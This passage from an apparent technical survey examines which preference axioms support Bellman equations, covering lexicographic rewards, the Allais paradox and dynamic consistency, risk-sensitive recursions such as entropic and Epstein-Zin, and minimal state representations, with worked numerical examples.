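It can also leave some pairs of policies unranked, even though the agent can compare every pair of lotteries over finite histories. In Jonsson's example, two undiscounted reward streams keep overtaking each other, and neither is at least as good as the other.

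Even with a constant discount factor, the rule can disagree with the Bellman values. Suppose γ = 0.5. One policy gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterward, while another gives nothing at first and then a reward of 1 in every later period. Both have a discounted value of 1, but the second policy's discounted total is below 1 after any finite number of steps, so the rule strictly prefers the first. Pitis avoids such cases by applying the VNM axioms to prospects that already run forever.

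### Rewards that are lists of numbers

Writing down a Markov reward function means accepting all of these axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can't encode goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts. Completeness excludes someone who has no view on how justice compares with mercy, and continuity excludes someone who would refuse even the slightest extra risk of disaster, whatever the gain.

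In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that if the other three VNM axioms hold without continuity, utility becomes a list of numbers that the agent compares lexicographically, so the second number matters only if the first numbers are equal. We can add any multiple of the first number to the second without changing the agent's ranking, because this shifts the second numbers of tied options equally, but adding a multiple of the second number to the first can change the ranking.

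Shakerinava and colleagues combine Hausner's theorem with memorylessness. Putting an event e in front of every lottery preserves the agent's ranking, so it can change utilities only in ways that keep a lexicographic order. This gives

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ)

where r(e) is now a list of rewards and Γ(e) a matrix. The matrix has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above it, so a lower priority never affects a higher one. If e ends the task, every entry is zero.

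The list in the theorem is finite, but Hausner's result guarantees a finite list only when there are finitely many outcomes, and here there are infinitely many sequences of events. Someone might think that, however long a life is, any chance of one more year outweighs everything a shorter life could offer. This person's preferences can be memoryless and still require an infinitely long list.

In Shakerinava and colleagues' main application, one outcome is so bad that the agent rejects any chance of it, however small, in favour of any safe alternative. Utility then has two parts. The first is the probability of staying safe minus 1. The second is the expected reward, with every unsafe history counting as zero. For an event with a reward r and a discount γ that neither ends the task nor causes the disaster,

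r(e) = (0, r)  and  Γ(e) = [1, 0; r, γ]

with the rows of the matrix separated by a semicolon.

Suppose an event has a reward of 5 and a discount of 0.9, and the continuation has a 2% chance of disaster and is otherwise worth 10. The continuation's utility is (−0.02, 9.8). Putting the event in front keeps the first number at −0.02 and changes the second to 5 + 5 × (−0.02) + 0.9 × 9.8 = 13.72. This is 98% of 14, the value of the whole sequence if it stays safe. The agent would still prefer a plan with a 1% chance of disaster and no reward, because −0.01 is greater than −0.02.

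The r in the lower-left corner of the matrix cancels the reward if a disaster follows. Every history that ends in disaster therefore has utility (−1, 0), so the agent gains nothing by postponing a disaster it can't avoid.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that every finite problem with lexicographic rewards has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, if every diagonal entry of the matrices is below 1. Their safety model has a 1 in the upper-left corner, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Their illustration avoids this problem because it ends after four steps.

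They admit that goals that can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice. If every available action carries a slightly different risk, the agent will always choose by risk and ignore its rewards.

### Records or prospects?

Pitis doubts that preferences over trajectories satisfy asymmetry and independence without further assumptions, because people who judge a trajectory often consider what might have happened. Prospects include what might have happened, but under his axioms the agent can't use most of that information. If the generalised Bellman relation holds and the discounted rewards converge, the utility of a prospect is the average of the discounted rewards along its possible trajectories. Pitis suggests deriving preferences over trajectories in this way.

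Under either approach, an action that creates a danger can get a low reward even if no harm follows. If a driver runs a red light and meets nobody, the record still includes running the light. But under both, a plan for a situation can matter to the agent only through what it contributes to the futures in which that situation arises. A designer who wants to reward good contingency plans for their own sake has to give up one of Pitis's axioms, even if the preferences are over prospects.

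The approaches also differ in which futures the agent must rank. Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to an environment, so their agent ranks histories that may be impossible, such as a chess game in which White keeps moving the same pawn to the same square. The same reward then applies in every environment. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use only trajectories that can occur in the given process.

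It is easier to ask people about records than about prospects, because we can show them two records to compare. If preferences are additive, we only need to ask about trajectories from a single starting state s₀. We can find the utility of a trajectory that starts elsewhere by putting a path from s₀ in front of it and subtracting the path's utility from the total. If preferences are memoryless but not additive, this subtraction gives the trajectory's utility times the path's multiplier, so the unit of utility in the other state remains unknown, as it did for the agent that moves between two rooms.

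But people who compare short records may not treat them as complete. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) studies choices that depend on the rewards in a record plus the value of what is likely to follow. Suppose two records each show a good machine running for one period and earning a reward of 10, but the machine is still good at the end of one and worn at the end of the other. An owner who expects to follow the best policy afterwards values the records at 42 and 34, while an owner who expects never to replace the machine values them at 34 and 18. If we treated these values as rewards alone, the records would differ by 8 for the first owner and 16 for the second, even though the owners have the same rewards and differ only in what they expect to do next.

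## Can independence be dropped without inconsistent choices over time?

People often violate independence, and the French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, presents it as two separate choices:

- one million dollars for sure, or a lottery with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing;
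- an 11% chance of one million, or a 10% chance of five million, with nothing otherwise.

The most common pattern is to take the sure million, but to prefer the 10% chance of five million to the 11% chance of one million. No expected utility function u fits both preferences. Preferring the sure million requires

0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0)

and preferring the 10% chance of five million requires the opposite inequality.

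### One choice in two trees

In 1968, Howard Raiffa turned these lotteries into decisions over time. Lotito's account of his argument uses two decision trees. In both, the player has an 11% chance of reaching a choice between a million for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of five million. Otherwise, the player gets a million in the "million tree" and nothing in the "zero tree". Since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10, the plans available in the two trees give the four lotteries above.

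Suppose a player assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 0.8 to winning one million and 1 to winning five million, but gives every chance of winning nothing three times its normal weight. A lottery's value is the weighted average of its utilities. Planning to gamble in the million tree is worth (0.10 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.8)/(0.10 + 0.89 + 3 × 0.01), or about 0.796.

| | Take the million | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
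| Value of the plan in the million tree | 0.800 | 0.796 |
| Value of the plan in the zero tree | 0.032 | 0.036 |
| Value at the choice itself, ignoring the rest of the tree | 0.800 | 0.769 |

The player plans to take the million in the million tree and to gamble in the zero tree. But the later choice is the same in both trees. If the player considers it afresh, they take the million, which breaks their plan for the zero tree. A player who preferred the gamble at that point would instead break their plan for the million tree.

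### Hammond's argument for independence

In 1988 Peter Hammond generalised this conflict into an argument for independence. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, give a short version, which has four premises once we separate them:

- Unrestricted trees: the agent has a way of choosing in every finite decision tree.
- Final probabilities: the agent ranks plans only by the lotteries over outcomes that they produce, and uses the same complete and transitive ranking in every tree.
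- Fresh start: the agent's choice at a later point doesn't depend on the tree in which that point appears.
- Follow-through: the agent's later choices are the ones that its best plan prescribes.

Suppose an agent prefers lottery p to lottery q, so it takes p when these are the only options. In a larger tree, it reaches the same choice with probability α and otherwise receives r. By the fresh start premise, it takes p here too. By follow-through, it must then prefer the plan to take p to the plan to take q. Since the agent ranks plans by their final probabilities, it prefers αp + (1 − α)r to αq + (1 − α)r, as independence requires. With continuity, this implies that the agent maximizes expected utility.

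Writers have used "consequentialism" for two different ideas, so someone who rejects it may be rejecting either one. Gul and Lantto use it for the fresh start premise. In 1988, Hammond used it for the idea that only the attainable consequences matter and not the shape of the tree. He used "consistency" for the requirement that the agent behave in part of a tree as it would if that part stood alone.

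The probability α must be positive. If it were zero, both plans would give r for certain, so both would be acceptable. The fresh start premise would then make any p and q equally acceptable everywhere, so the agent would be indifferent to everything. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, excludes branches with zero probability for this reason.

In the 2022 version, the agent avoids consequences that it could have predicted it would regret. In an example Hammond borrows from Leonard Savage, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio, for a total of $2,228.41. He realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Ordering the radio would be a mistake rather than bad luck, because he could foresee the regret before buying. Hammond proves that preferences can support behaviour that avoids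 such regret in all finite trees only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence.

But the car buyer ends up with the same car, radio and bank balance whether he buys the radio with the car or separately, whereas defenders of the Allais choices deny that the player faces the same situation in both trees. Whether the player in the zero tree has anything to regret depends on the fresh start premise. Pitis's assumption of Markov preference plays the same role in an MDP.

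### Should risks that never materialised count?

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects treating later choices as a fresh start. According to Gul and Lantto, he argues that a risk someone has borne is gone "in the sense of having been consumed" but can still matter. For example, someone who ate pasta for lunch may want something else for dinner. The player in the zero tree has already come through an 89% chance of getting nothing, and can take this into account in the later choice. The player then compares 0.036 with 0.032, instead of 0.769 with 0.8, and gambles as planned.

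This makes choices consistent by definition, since the agent always uses the original ranking of complete plans, but it requires a larger state. To choose correctly, the agent may need to know the probability of having reached its current position and the outcomes it could have received elsewhere. Those outcomes depend on its plans for branches it can no longer reach. It is also unclear where the tree begins, because anyone who enters the zero tree has already survived many other risks.

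Gul and Lantto seek a compromise. They keep the assumptions that the agent uses one continuous ranking of final lotteries in every tree and prefers lotteries that shift probability towards better outcomes, but they replace the fresh start with a weaker condition. If all the options at a later point were already available at the start, and one of them was among the best choices then, that option must still be acceptable at the later point. The agent can't be disappointed, because this option remains available, and can't be elated, because nothing new has appeared.

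This condition is equivalent to betweenness, which requires that someone who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Independence is stronger because it also covers mixtures with a third lottery.

Betweenness is also equivalent to a condition that allows each later choice to be optimised separately. Suppose a commuter has two best plans, one to drive in rain and cycle in sunshine, the other to take the bus in rain and walk in sunshine. Under this condition, driving in rain and walking in sunshine must also be a best plan.

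The Allais player satisfies betweenness and needs to remember only one number, the value v of the best plan for the whole tree. The player subtracts v from each outcome's utility and triples the result for the outcome of getting nothing. A plan is worth more than v exactly when the average of these adjusted utilities is above zero, so within a given tree the player can maximise that average.

| | v | Nothing | One million | Five million | Average for the gamble |
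|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million tree | 0.8 | −2.4 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.036 |
| Zero tree | 0.036 | −0.107 | 0.764 | 0.964 | 0.867 |

The sure million beats the gamble in the million tree (0 to −0.036) and loses to it in the zero tree (0.764 to 0.867), so adding v to the state lets the player carry out both plans. To find v, one can guess a value and solve the tree by ordinary backward induction with the adjusted utilities. If the result is positive, the guess was too low, and if negative, too high.

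Some of Machina's examples violate even betweenness. In one, a mother has one treat and two children, and is indifferent about which child gets it, but prefers tossing a coin to simply choosing. After the toss, she gives the treat to the winner and doesn't want to toss again. Gul and Lantto think such cases are less relevant to a theory of rational choice under risk because they depend on fairness and on a prize that can't be divided. One could also remove the violation by describing the outcome as a treat won in a fair toss. Hammond does this with feelings of regret, which he regards as part of a consequence. The same approach would make the choices of an Allais player who is truly upset by a missed chance satisfy independence, but a theorist who can always redescribe outcomes in this way can make almost any behaviour satisfy it.

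Hill (2020) argues that economists' usual formal statement of dynamic consistency is mistaken, and that a better one removes the conflict with non-expected utility. He discusses Daniel Ellsberg's version of the problem, in which the probabilities are unknown. An investor chooses between winning 10 million on red and winning it on green, and in one case also wins 10 million on blue whichever they choose. As in the Allais trees, both options include the extra prize, so under expected utility it should not affect the choice.

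### Keeping the fresh start and giving up reduction

Uzi Segal showed in 1990 that a person can still evaluate each later choice afresh if they give up the reduction of compound lotteries. They replace each later lottery with its certainty equivalent, the sure amount they find equally good, and then evaluate the earlier stage. Improving any later part of the tree then always improves the whole.

If the Allais player does this, they take the million in both trees. In the zero tree, the gamble is as good as a sure amount with a utility of 0.769, so the plan to gamble is worth 0.11 × 0.769/(0.11 + 3 × 0.89), or about 0.030, and taking the million is worth 0.032. The player plans to take the million and does so. They still make the usual Allais choices when each lottery is a single draw, because a 10% chance of five million is then worth 0.036 instead of 0.030.

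A Bellman equation for this player can use the ordinary state. But the same 10% chance of five million is worth 0.036 when it is resolved in one draw and 0.030 when it is resolved in two, so the value of a plan depends on the number of draws as well as the final probabilities. A modeller who merges two time steps into one may therefore change what the player should do.

Kreps and Porteus also give up reduction, but they keep independence at each date. Someone with their preferences therefore can't make the usual Allais choices among lotteries that all resolve together, so caring about when uncertainty resolves isn't enough to explain those choices.

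If one also wants a single type of model for the whole plan and for every stage, betweenness and rank-dependent models allow preferences to depart from expected utility in at most one stage (Sarin and Wakker, 1998). Rank-dependent models weight each outcome according to its rank among the possible outcomes.

### Living with inconsistency

Someone can also keep the fresh start and the original ranking of final lotteries, and accept that the two will conflict. Lotito describes three ways of doing so, using an example from Hammond. A person would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, but will want to continue once addicted. A myopic person starts, intending to stop, but never does. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't start. A resolute person starts and stops as planned, despite wanting to continue.

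In the zero tree, the myopic player plans to gamble but then takes the sure million. The sophisticated player foresees this switch and, to have the sure million removed, would accept a cut in the chance of reaching the gamble from 11% to about 9.8%. An ordinary maximiser never gains from losing an option.

The sophisticated player needs two calculations at every choice, one to predict what they will do and another to judge that behaviour from the start of the tree. The usual Bellman equation combines them, because the later agent maximises the same value that the earlier agent cares about. The resolute player avoids the loss, but has to remember the plan. Edward McClennen developed this approach, which leads to much the same behaviour as Machina's. But Machina's player still wants to gamble when the time comes, while the resolute player gambles against their current preference.

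### A risk limit in a small MDP

Designers face the same problem when they limit an agent's risk. In *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*, Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel consider an agent that seeks the highest expected return while keeping its probability of a positive return at or above 50%. The agent's first choice determines the probabilities of reaching states X and Y, and it then acts once more. Returns can be −1, 1 or 10.

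| State and action | Expected return | Probability of a positive return |
|---|---|---|
| X, cautious | 0.2 | 60% |
| X, bold | 1.2 | 20% |
| Y, cautious | 1.1 | 60% |
| Y, bold | 2.3 | 30% |

One initial action leads to X with probability 0.2 and to Y with probability 0.8. The best deterministic policy takes this action, then acts boldly in X and cautiously in Y. It has an expected return of 1.12 and a 52% chance of a positive return. The other initial action leads to X with probability 0.6, and the same choices in X and Y would then give a positive return only 36% of the time, which breaks the limit. So whether the agent can acceptably act boldly in X depends on how likely it was to reach X.

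Backward induction can't find this policy because it chooses the action in X before the calculation accounts for how the agent gets there. If the designer imposes the 50% limit separately in X and Y, backward induction works again, but the expected return falls to 0.92. Random policies reduce the loss. The best one has an expected return of 1.32, or 1.29 if it must respect the limit in each state.

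Drawing on earlier mathematical work, Defourny and colleagues conclude that the criteria compatible with Bellman's method are mainly those of the form

f⁻¹(E[f(R)])

where R is the total return and f is an increasing function. These criteria rank policies by expected utility, so they satisfy independence. They allow the agent to be risk-averse about its return, although it may have to include its accumulated reward in the state.

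To model other attitudes to risk, one can start from a recursion and apply a risk measure at every step. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* covers both this approach and applying the measure once to the total reward. Defourny and colleagues point out that the recursive approach makes choices consistent over time but gives up a clear target for the distribution of the final return. In their example, a designer who cares about an overall limit of 50% gets a policy that meets a stricter limit.

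### Does discounting imply risk neutrality?

Bellman's method doesn't require risk neutrality, since f can be curved. But Matthew Sobel proved in 2013 that some axioms for discounting imply risk neutrality. His is one of the few derivations Pitis found that cover random outcomes.

Sobel considers preferences over random streams of payoffs, which he treats as vectors. Three of his axioms are familiar: a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and the requirement that the person isn't indifferent to everything. The fourth, decomposition, is unusual, and the result depends mostly on it. Together the axioms imply unique discount factors such that comparing streams amounts to comparing their random present values. If a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function also represents the preferences, it must be affine in those present values, so the person is risk-neutral about them.

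Risk neutrality can follow from assuming that two payments together are always worth the sum of their separate values. Suppose one ticket pays 10 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays 10 if the same coin lands tails. Someone who cares only about probabilities and payoffs values them equally. Together they pay 10 for sure, so each must be worth half as much as a sure 10. A sure 5 is also worth half as much as a sure 10, because two sure 5s add up to a sure 10. Each ticket is therefore exactly as good as a sure 5.

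The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't have this consequence, because they concern mixing gambles rather than adding their payoffs. Owning both tickets adds their payoffs in each state of the world. A half-half mixture gives the person one ticket or the other, and still pays 10 only half of the time. Independence makes utility linear in probabilities, while the ticket argument also makes it linear in payoffs.

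In *Preferences, Risk Neutrality and Risk-Sensitive Mdps* (2024), Alexander and Sobel prove that four axioms, including decomposition, give a utility function that is a weakly monotonic function of a linear one. Utility can be taken as linear if and only if the converse of decomposition also holds. Earlier derivations of discounting had assumed this converse. Without the converse, preferences can be consistent with discounting but not with risk neutrality.

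For example, someone saving for a debt of 100 may care about the present value of their income only up to 100. This capped value is weakly monotonic in present value, since it rises to 100 and then stays flat. If the person ranks gambles by their expected capped value, a fair coin toss between present values of 0 and 200 is worth the same as a certain 50, although the toss has an average present value of 100. The person still discounts future income and satisfies independence, but in an MDP the state has to record how much of the debt their past income already covers.

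An agent that is risk-neutral over rewards can still be risk-averse over income. Suppose the reward for a period is the square root of that period's income. A sure income of 100 gives a reward of 10, while a fair coin toss between incomes of 0 and 225 gives an average reward of 7.5. The agent turns down the toss, although the toss has the higher average income, and its Bellman equation is still linear in continuation value.

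Even with a curved utility function in each period, someone who adds up utilities over time is still neutral toward some risks. Suppose they don't discount and could receive the same payment on either or both of two days. One option guarantees exactly one payment, and the other is a fair coin toss between two payments and none. They are indifferent between these options, however curved the daily utilities are. *Once Upon a Time Preference* distinguishes a dislike of uneven consumption from an intrinsic aversion to risk, and criticises discounted expected utility for using a single function for both.

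Pitis's generalised Bellman relation is less restrictive because its discount can depend on the action. Suppose each payment has a reward of 0.5 and a discount of 0.5, and a day without a payment has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. One payment is worth 0.5, and two are worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The toss between two payments and none is worth 0.375, so the person prefers one payment for sure. The relation is linear in continuation utility, but the person is averse to risk in the total number of payments. The discount of 0.5 makes each later payment worth less because the person has already received one, not because the person is impatient.

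## Which Bellman equations remain without independence?

The Allais player who replaces each later lottery with its certainty equivalent can use a Bellman equation on the ordinary state. The same construction works for many other attitudes to risk:

V(s) = max over a of W(s, a, M[V(s′)])

Here M turns the uncertain value of the next state into a certainty equivalent, and the aggregator W combines the result with the present payoff. In the recursions that Haskell studies, M[V(s′)] must equal v when V(s′) is certain to be v, and M must not fall when V(s′) rises in some states and falls in none. W must not fall when its last argument rises.

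As with the Kreps-Porteus recursion, backward induction works because a better continuation never lowers today's value. It doesn't require M to be an average.

Many recursions that look nonlinear still satisfy independence at each date. Suppose M has the form

M[V] = f⁻¹(E[f(V)])

for some increasing function f. If we measure utility by f(V) instead of V, the agent ranks risks that resolve next period by their average, and the curvature moves into W. The result is a Kreps-Porteus recursion. An agent gives up independence at each date only if no such f exists, as with the Allais player or the cautious person who judged two coins by their worst outcomes.

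### Several values for one coin toss

In the formulas below, V′ stands for the value of the next state.

- Epstein-Zin: V = [(1 − γ)c^(1−ρ) + γM^(1−ρ)]^(1/(1−ρ)), with M = (E[V′^(1−α)])^(1/(1−α)). Here c is consumption, α is relative risk aversion (RRA), and ρ is 1 divided by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS).
- Entropic: V = R + γM, with M = (1/θ) ln E[exp(θV′)]. A negative θ means risk aversion. M approaches the average as θ approaches 0, and the lowest possible value as θ goes to minus infinity.
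- Worst case: V = R + γM, where M is the lowest average of V′ under any probabilities in a given set.

The Epstein-Zin and entropic versions satisfy independence at each date, where f is a power function for Epstein-Zin and an exponential function for the entropic version. The formulas for ρ = 1 and α = 1 are limits of the formulas above.

Suppose the present payoff is zero, the discount is 0.9, and a fair coin decides whether the continuation is worth 0 or 10.

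| Rule | Certainty equivalent | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 4.5 |
| Entropic, θ = −0.2 | 2.83 | 2.55 |
| Epstein-Zin, RRA ¾ and EIS 2 | 0.625 | 0.51 |
| Worst case, chance of 10 between 40% and 60% | 4 | 3.6 |
| Worst case, any chance of 10 | 0 | 0 |

(In the Epstein-Zin row, the discount multiplies the square root of the certainty equivalent, so the certainty equivalent itself shrinks by 0.9² = 0.81.)

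The entropic and worst-case rules are closely related. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, collect results showing that for negative θ the entropic certainty equivalent equals

min over q of { E_q[V′] + D(q, P)/|θ| }

where P is the true distribution of the next state and D(q, P) is the relative entropy, a measure of how far q departs from P. The agent values the toss as if an adversary could change the odds at a cost. With θ = −0.2, the adversary cuts the chance of 10 from 50% to about 12%. This lowers the average to 1.19, and the cost of the change adds 1.64, which gives 2.83. Under the worst-case rule, the adversary pays nothing for odds inside the given set and can't choose any others.

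The worst-case rule violates independence, as an example with two coins shows. The first coin's chance of heads can be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Plan A yields 10 on heads and nothing on tails, and plan B does the reverse, so each has a certainty equivalent of 4 under the rule. If the agent tosses a second coin, known to be fair, after the first to choose between the plans, the mixture has a 50% chance of yielding 10 whatever the first coin's odds, so it is worth 5. Independence requires an even mixture of two equally good plans to be as good as either, which here would make it worth 4.

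An agent that considers only the worst outcome also has weaker reasons to stick to its plans. In the toss between 0 and 10, planning to throw the 10 away is worth the same beforehand as planning to keep it, because the worst outcome is 0 either way. Backward induction still finds an optimal policy, but it rejects some policies that are equally good when judged at the start.

### Applying the entropic measure once or at every step

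The entropic value of 2.55 comes from taking the certainty equivalent next period and then discounting it. The agent could instead discount first and apply the entropic measure once, to the total. The discounted total is 0 or 9, so this gives

(1/−0.2) × ln[(1 + exp(−1.8))/2] ≈ 2.70

The difference arises because discounting rescales the risk parameter. We can rewrite the discounted certainty equivalent as

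(γ/θ) ln E[exp(θV′)] = (1/(θ/γ)) ln E[exp((θ/γ) × γV′)]

The right-hand side is the entropic measure of the discounted value γV′, with θ/γ in place of θ. Since θ/γ is about −0.22 here, an agent that uses the recursion is more averse to risk in the discounted total than one that applies the measure once to that total with θ = −0.2. The two calculations agree when γ = 1.

The recursive agent would also pay 2.70 for the same gamble if the toss took place today, so the gap of 0.15 measures its preference for early resolution. The agent that applies the measure once doesn't care when the toss takes place. It maximises the expected value of an exponential function of the total, and so satisfies independence over whole futures.

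But that agent's attitude to risk depends on the date. For a payoff n periods away, it uses the parameter θγⁿ. Twenty periods ahead, it would accept about 4.7 in place of the toss between 0 and 10, which is close to risk neutrality. Suppose it will be able to choose between the toss and a sure 2.9 next period. Today the toss is worth 2.70 and the sure payment 0.9 × 2.9 = 2.61, so it plans to toss. If it made a fresh calculation next period, the toss would be worth 2.83 and it would take the 2.9. To carry out its plan, it has to include the current risk parameter in the state:

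V(s, θ) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γM_γθ[V(s′, γθ)] }

where M_γθ is the entropic certainty equivalent with parameter γθ. So a designer has to choose between indifference to timing, which requires a clock in the state, and a recursion on the original state, which makes the agent care when it learns things.

### Three conditions for a recursion

Rosas and colleagues generalise this comparison. Their agent assigns a return to each complete trajectory and then values the distribution of returns with a single rule F. They prove that the agent's values satisfy a Bellman recursion under three conditions.

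The dynamics condition requires a summary of the history that determines the probabilities of the next state after each action and that the agent can update one step at a time. The current state is such a summary in an MDP, and a belief about the hidden state works as one when the agent can't observe the state directly.

The return condition requires the return to be built up step by step, for example by adding or multiplying. Each contribution may depend on the history only through another updatable summary. With discounted rewards, this summary has to include the running discount γᵗ. If F is the average, we can divide the value by γᵗ and recover the usual equation on the original state. If F is the entropic measure, we can't factor out γᵗ this way, because rescaling the total doesn't rescale the measure by the same factor, so γᵗ has to stay in the state.

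The third condition, on F, has two parts. First, applying F to a two-stage draw all at once must give the same result as applying it to the later stage and then to the earlier one. Second, if part of the return is already known, F of the whole return must depend only on the known part and F of the remainder.

The agent's state for planning combines the two summaries. The complete history would always suffice, as Rosas and colleagues point out, but a recursion on it saves no work. For the optimal values to satisfy a Bellman equation as well, F and the rule for combining returns must be monotonic, and some policy must attain the optimum.

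Suppose returns add and F has the form f⁻¹(E[f(Z)]). The first part of the condition on F always holds, because f cancels f⁻¹ between the stages. For the second part, take a remainder that is certain to be m. With a known return of k, F of the whole is then k + m. Any uncertain remainder with F equal to m must give the same result, so

F[k + Z] = k + F[Z]

for every k and Z. Adding k to every outcome therefore leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. By the uniqueness part of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, f(x + k) must be a positive affine function of f(x). The only increasing functions with this property for every k are, up to scale and zero point, straight lines and exponentials. These give the average and the entropic measure, which Rosas and colleagues call log-sum-exp.

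The agent that judged a path by the square root of its total reward fails this test, because it values the toss between 0 and 10 at 2.5 on its own but at 4.70 when added to a known return of 16. If returns multiply instead of adding, the same argument leads to power functions and the logarithm, because taking logarithms turns products into sums.

The average of the worst half of outcomes fails the other part. Suppose a fair coin is tossed twice. If the first toss is heads, the second decides between 0 and 10, and if it is tails, between 4 and 6. The worst two of the four equally likely outcomes are 0 and 4, which average 2. If the agent applies the rule at each stage, it values heads at 0 and tails at 4, then keeps only the worse value, 0. Rosas and colleagues show that changing the probabilities, here to one half each for 0 and 4, restores an ordinary average. But the new probabilities depend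 on which outcomes are worst under the policy, so one cannot set them before evaluating it.

A similar difficulty arises for worst-case rules when the adversary must make one choice for several steps. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is between 40% and 60% and stays the same for two tosses, and the agent wins 10 if the tosses differ. The chance of winning is lowest at either extreme, where it is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%, so the gamble is worth 4.8. In the recursion, the adversary can choose again after the first toss and give the opposite result only a 40% chance, which lowers the value to 4. The two values agree only if the set of possible distributions allows a separate choice at each step, which is called rectangularity.

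A modeller can still start with a recursion and use a rule that fails these tests. Averaging the worst half at every stage is a coherent way to plan, but in the example above it gives 0, which is not the average of the worst half of the final outcomes.

Rosas and colleagues also use log-sum-exp to put several Bellman equations on one scale. The agent applies it to the next state with one parameter and to its own action with another. In the second case, the actions come from a reference policy, such as one that picks each action equally often.

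| Parameter for actions | Parameter for the next state | Resulting equation |
|---|---|---|
| +∞ | 0 | Ordinary |
| +∞ | Finite and not 0 | Entropic |
| +∞ | −∞ | Worst case |
| Finite and positive | 0 | Soft |

If the reference policy in the soft equation is uniform, a menu of n actions is worth ln(n)/β less than under Pitis's axioms. The same is true for an agent with κ = 1 in Fudenberg and Strzalecki's model. This difference doesn't affect the agent's choices if every menu has the same number of actions.

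### Preferring the plan that turns out worse

The condition M[k + V] = k + M[V] also matters for avoiding dominated plans. If plan B leads to a better stream of payoffs than plan A however the chance events turn out, it seems natural to require the agent to prefer B. The monotonicity of M doesn't guarantee this, because M compares only continuations, and the plans may also differ in their earlier payoffs.

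The Epstein-Zin person with an RRA of ¾ and an EIS of 2 violates this requirement. If x is the square root of this person's value V, the recursion becomes

x = r + 0.9 × (E[√x′])²

where r depends only on present consumption. Plan A gives r = 0 now, followed by a fair toss between continuations worth 10 and 20. Plan B gives r = 10 now, followed by a toss between 0 and 10. Whichever way the coin lands, B's stream is better by 1:

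| | If the coin lands badly | If the coin lands well | Epstein-Zin value | Entropic value, θ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 18 | 13.11 | 11.55 |
| Plan B | 10 | 19 | 12.25 | 12.55 |

The Epstein-Zin agent nevertheless prefers A. By the time of the toss, B's payoff of 10 is in the past, and the agent faces a gamble that may leave it with nothing. The entropic agent prefers B by exactly 1, because adding a sure amount to a gamble doesn't change the agent's attitude to the risk.

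A short argument shows how far this generalises when V = R + γM. Receiving k now and then the uncertain continuation X leads to the same utility in every case as receiving nothing now and then X + k/γ. An agent that respects dominance must be indifferent between them, so

k + γM[X] = γM[X + k/γ]

Dividing by γ gives the same condition as before. Among certainty equivalents of the form f⁻¹(E[f(V)]), only the average and the entropic measure satisfy it. Epstein-Zin preferences therefore satisfy it only if RRA equals 1/EIS or the EIS is 1. In the first case, they are ordinary discounted expected utility. In the second, taking logarithms of V turns the Epstein-Zin equation into the entropic one with θ = 1 − RRA. Pitis's generalised Bellman relation also satisfies the condition when the value of a plan is the average of the utilities along its possible trajectories.

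In 2017, Antoine Bommier, Asen Kochov and François Le Grand studied recursive preferences that respect dominance and, according to Haskell, found that this requirement greatly restricts the certainty equivalents a recursion can use. Someone who prefers plan A could reply that comparing completed streams leaves out what it is like to go through the risk with nothing in reserve. That concern is reasonable, but acting on it means sometimes choosing a plan that is certain to turn out worse by one's own ranking of sure streams.

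### How much of the past the state must record

If past payoffs should affect how an agent handles risk, the state has to record something about them. Haskell's theory derives what it has to record. Its axioms concern pairs of a history and a plan for consumption from then on:

- At each date the person has a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of these pairs, and at the last date it agrees with a given terminal value.
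- A plan that is at least as good in every next state is at least as good beforehand.
- Higher consumption now is better if the continuation is equally good in every next state.
- The ranking of uncertain continuations, described by the utility they bring in each next state, doesn't depend on present consumption.

None of these is independence. Haskell adds an assumption that the person's attitude to risk has a continuous and monotone certainty equivalent, and that for each uncertain continuation some other plan gives its certainty equivalent in every next state. This assumption supplies much of M's structure directly. Together with the axioms, it gives the recursion

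U(h, c, f) = W(h, c, M_h[U′])

where h is the history, c is present consumption, f is the plan for later and U′ is utility in the next period. Both W and the certainty equivalent M_h may depend on the whole history.

The theory then replaces the history with a smaller state by pooling equivalent histories, under the two conditions that Haskell adds to Pitis's grouping. Haskell proves that this state is minimal, meaning that any other state that supports a recursion for the same utilities must distinguish at least as many histories.

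A person who gets used to a standard of living might have utility √(c − z) in each period, where c is consumption and z is a habit stock. After each period, the new stock is the average of the old stock and that period's consumption. If the stock starts at 1, consuming 3 and then 6 raises it to 2 and then 4, while consuming 5 in both periods raises it to 3 and then 4. The person evaluates every future plan the same way after either history, so the state only has to include the current stock, 4.

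That number affects choices. Suppose that in the last period the person can consume 8 for sure or take a fair toss between 4 and 16. With a stock of 4, the sure option gives √4 = 2 and the toss an average of about 1.73, so the person takes the sure option. Someone who started with a stock of 1 and consumed 1 in each period still has a stock of 1. For this person the sure option gives about 2.65 and the toss 2.80, so they take the toss. The Bellman equation is

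V_t(s, z) = max over c of { √(c − z) + γE[V_{t+1}(s′, ½z + ½c)] }

This example also shows why the axiom about higher consumption holds the continuation's utility fixed. Consuming more today raises tomorrow's stock, so the same consumption tomorrow brings less utility.

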